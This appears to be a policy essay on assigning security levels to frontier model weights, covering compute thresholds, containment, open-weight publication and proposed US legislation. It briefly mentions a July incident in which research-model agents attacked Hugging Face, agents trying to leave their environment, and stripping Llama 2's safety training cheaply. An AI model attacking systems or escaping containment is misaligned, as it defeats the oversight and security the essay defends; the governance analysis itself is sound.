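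Toh and Jain would provisionally place a system in the next tier up if its developer has not shown that it is safe. This is a good default at the lower security levels, where moving up one level adds little burden. At the top it would amount to a ban, because a new model that seemed to need SL3 would have to start at SL4, which no frontier developer had reached by August 2026. A more practical rule would secure the weights at the level suggested by training compute, but run the riskiest tests under conditions one level stricter.

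For containment, the minimum tier that they base on compute should apply only until the tests are complete.

### One model from training to release

Suppose a standard requires SL2 above 10^24 FLOP, SL3 above 10^25 and SL4 above 10^26, until tests justify something else. These lines are only for illustration. A developer plans a model that uses 200 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens:

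6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Reinforcement learning should add another 10^25, for a total of 4.6 × 10^25. The table tracks the model and a smaller one made from it.

| Stage | Evidence | Level for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training starts | Planned compute of 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP | SL3, provisional |
| Short tests after training | Better at hacking than the company's older models | SL3, provisional, with long tests only at an isolated site |
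| Full tests | SL3 for biology and AI research; between SL3 and SL4 for hacking | SL4 |
| The company distils a smaller model | No tests of the smaller model yet | SL4, inherited |
| Tests of the smaller model | No result above SL3 | SL3 for the smaller model |
| Eighteen months later | Two outside teams put the original's hacking ability clearly below the SL4 line | SL3 for the original, after a notice period |

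The hacking result is uncertain, so the company uses the top of its range. The model therefore needs SL4, but the company's data centres provide only SL3. The company can move the weights to the isolated site, delete the other copies and stop using the model for ordinary work until it has built something better. OpenAI did much of this in July, when it put the research model's weights in restricted storage, removed available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. A model that isn't running can't escape, and very few people need access to it.

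The smaller model starts at its parent's level because it may have learned the same dangerous skills. OpenAI applied similar caution when it stopped work on derivatives of the research model. Starting at the parent's level would also be a sensible default for fine-tuned and quantised versions. The developer can still earn a lower level through testing, which gives the company in the example a way to sell a derived model while the original stays contained.

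The company needs to retest the original model whenever it adds training, better tools, more reasoning time or more autonomy, and should also retest it on a fixed schedule. If something unexpected happens, such as an agent trying to leave its environment, the company should raise the level immediately and then run the tests.

Moving a model down a level should be slower than moving it up. A thief who copies the weights during a month at SL3 will still have them after the company returns to SL4. Before lowering the level, the company should therefore need at least two tests with different methods, including one by outsiders who can train the model further. The whole range of uncertainty in the results should lie below the threshold for the higher level. A notice period would give other experts time to object.

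There are three good reasons to move a model to a lower level. The first test result may have been wrong. Defences outside the company may have improved, for instance because software makers have fixed the kinds of flaw the model could find. Or the weights of an equally dangerous model may already be public. The cost of the current level isn't a good enough reason.

### Why published weights cannot move up

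Publishing a model's weights is the most extreme way to lower its security level, and the developer can't reverse it. While a developer hosts a model, it can monitor and limit the model's use, update its safeguards or withdraw it. Toh and Jain point out that the developer loses all these options for every copy someone else downloads.

Suppose a better elicitation method appears a year after release and shows that a model thought to need SL2 needs SL4. If the developer still holds the only copies, it can move them to SL4 that week. If it has published them, it can take down its download page, but it can't recall the copies other people have or even find out who has them.

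The original test result also stops applying once people change the model. They can fine-tune it, merge it with other models or connect it to new tools, then publish the new version for others to change again. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for under $200. A test of the original model's refusals would have revealed little about that version.

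A developer should test a model more severely before publishing its weights than before selling access to it. It should at least train the model on dangerous tasks, measure how much it improves, and leave a margin for methods that don't exist yet. Waiting also helps, because publication can't be reversed. A company that keeps a model private for six months can still publish it afterwards, with better evidence about how people use it.

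Open weights have benefits, such as independent research, private use on one's own machines and less dependence on a few companies. They can also help with security. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, noted that a Chinese open-source model helped with the defence in the July incident. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded to the attack by calling for every defender to have broad access to AI.

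That is a good argument for publishing models up to some level of hacking ability, especially if attackers already have equivalent ones. It is much weaker for the first model to reach a new level, because defenders need time to find and repair flaws, and a developer can give them early access through its own servers without publishing the weights. Toh and Jain accept that some weights will leak and that developers in some countries will publish regardless. Their approach would slow the spread of frontier models and make it more expensive, but would not stop it.

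### Developers, independent bodies and governments

Developers currently assign their own levels. They know their models best and can act quickly, but they have a commercial reason to choose low levels. They can also fail to grasp what is happening even when they have the relevant alerts. OpenAI's staff did so in the July incident, partly because one team's information did not reach the leaders responsible for the response.

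Toh and Jain propose that independent bodies certify a model's tier against published tests. METR and Redwood showed how outsiders can help when they corrected the common belief that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity, including the raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited their analysis to 7–13 July, and they published it six weeks after the attack. An outside body that assigns levels would need access to the model from the start and the freedom to choose what to examine.

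Governments can compel access, punish a developer that refuses, and draw on intelligence about likely thieves, which matters most at SL4 and SL5. Their weakness is limited capacity to carry out assessments. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement for federal assessment is only as effective as the agency responsible for it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department. The same analysis suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

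Three proposals in the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None was law in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Status | Who examines models | Main power over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | Independent auditors, in the July version | Suspend development or deployment, in the July version |
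| MONITOR Act | Announced on 3 December | The new regulator | Approve advanced models before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft released on 2 December | Government evaluators inside companies | Stop dangerous models in an emergency; limit the growth of capabilities |

The FRONTIER Act relies most on outside auditors. The July version requires independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Under an earlier draft, CAISI would have licensed the auditors, and developers could have been fined $1 million for each violation, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A fine of that size would hardly matter to a frontier company unless it committed many violations.

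The July version of the bill would have overridden new state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Transformer reports that the revised version would leave stronger state laws in place but sets no binding federal safety standards. Auditors could then check whether a developer follows its own plan for protecting weights, but they could not require a better plan.

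Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is stricter about release, but approval before release comes late for containment. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the July attack, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have covered it. Earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff called putting monitors inside companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law to require it.

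Of the three, the SAFE AI Act is best suited to models still under test. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stronger rules. The emergency power alone would have been of little use in July, because OpenAI did not know about the emergency for a week. Evaluators working inside the company would have been more likely to notice it, if they could see test runs as well as finished models. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, and several new generations of models could appear in that time.

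Public accounts of the three proposals focus on approving, auditing or stopping models, so the new regulator would probably have to write the detailed security levels for weights. It could divide the work of assigning levels according to how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A developer would set the provisional level from a published table and could raise it at any time, since it needs to act the same day and is unlikely to abuse that power. Independent testers would supply the evidence for the final level. The regulator would confirm any level of SL4 or above, and any reduction.

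The regulator would also need a rule for its own delays. If a missed deadline automatically lowered a model's level, a developer could benefit from overloading the regulator with requests, so the model should stay at its current level until the regulator decides. Waiting would be expensive for developers if the regulator were short of staff, so Congress would have to give it enough people to test every frontier model, or let it charge developers for the testing.
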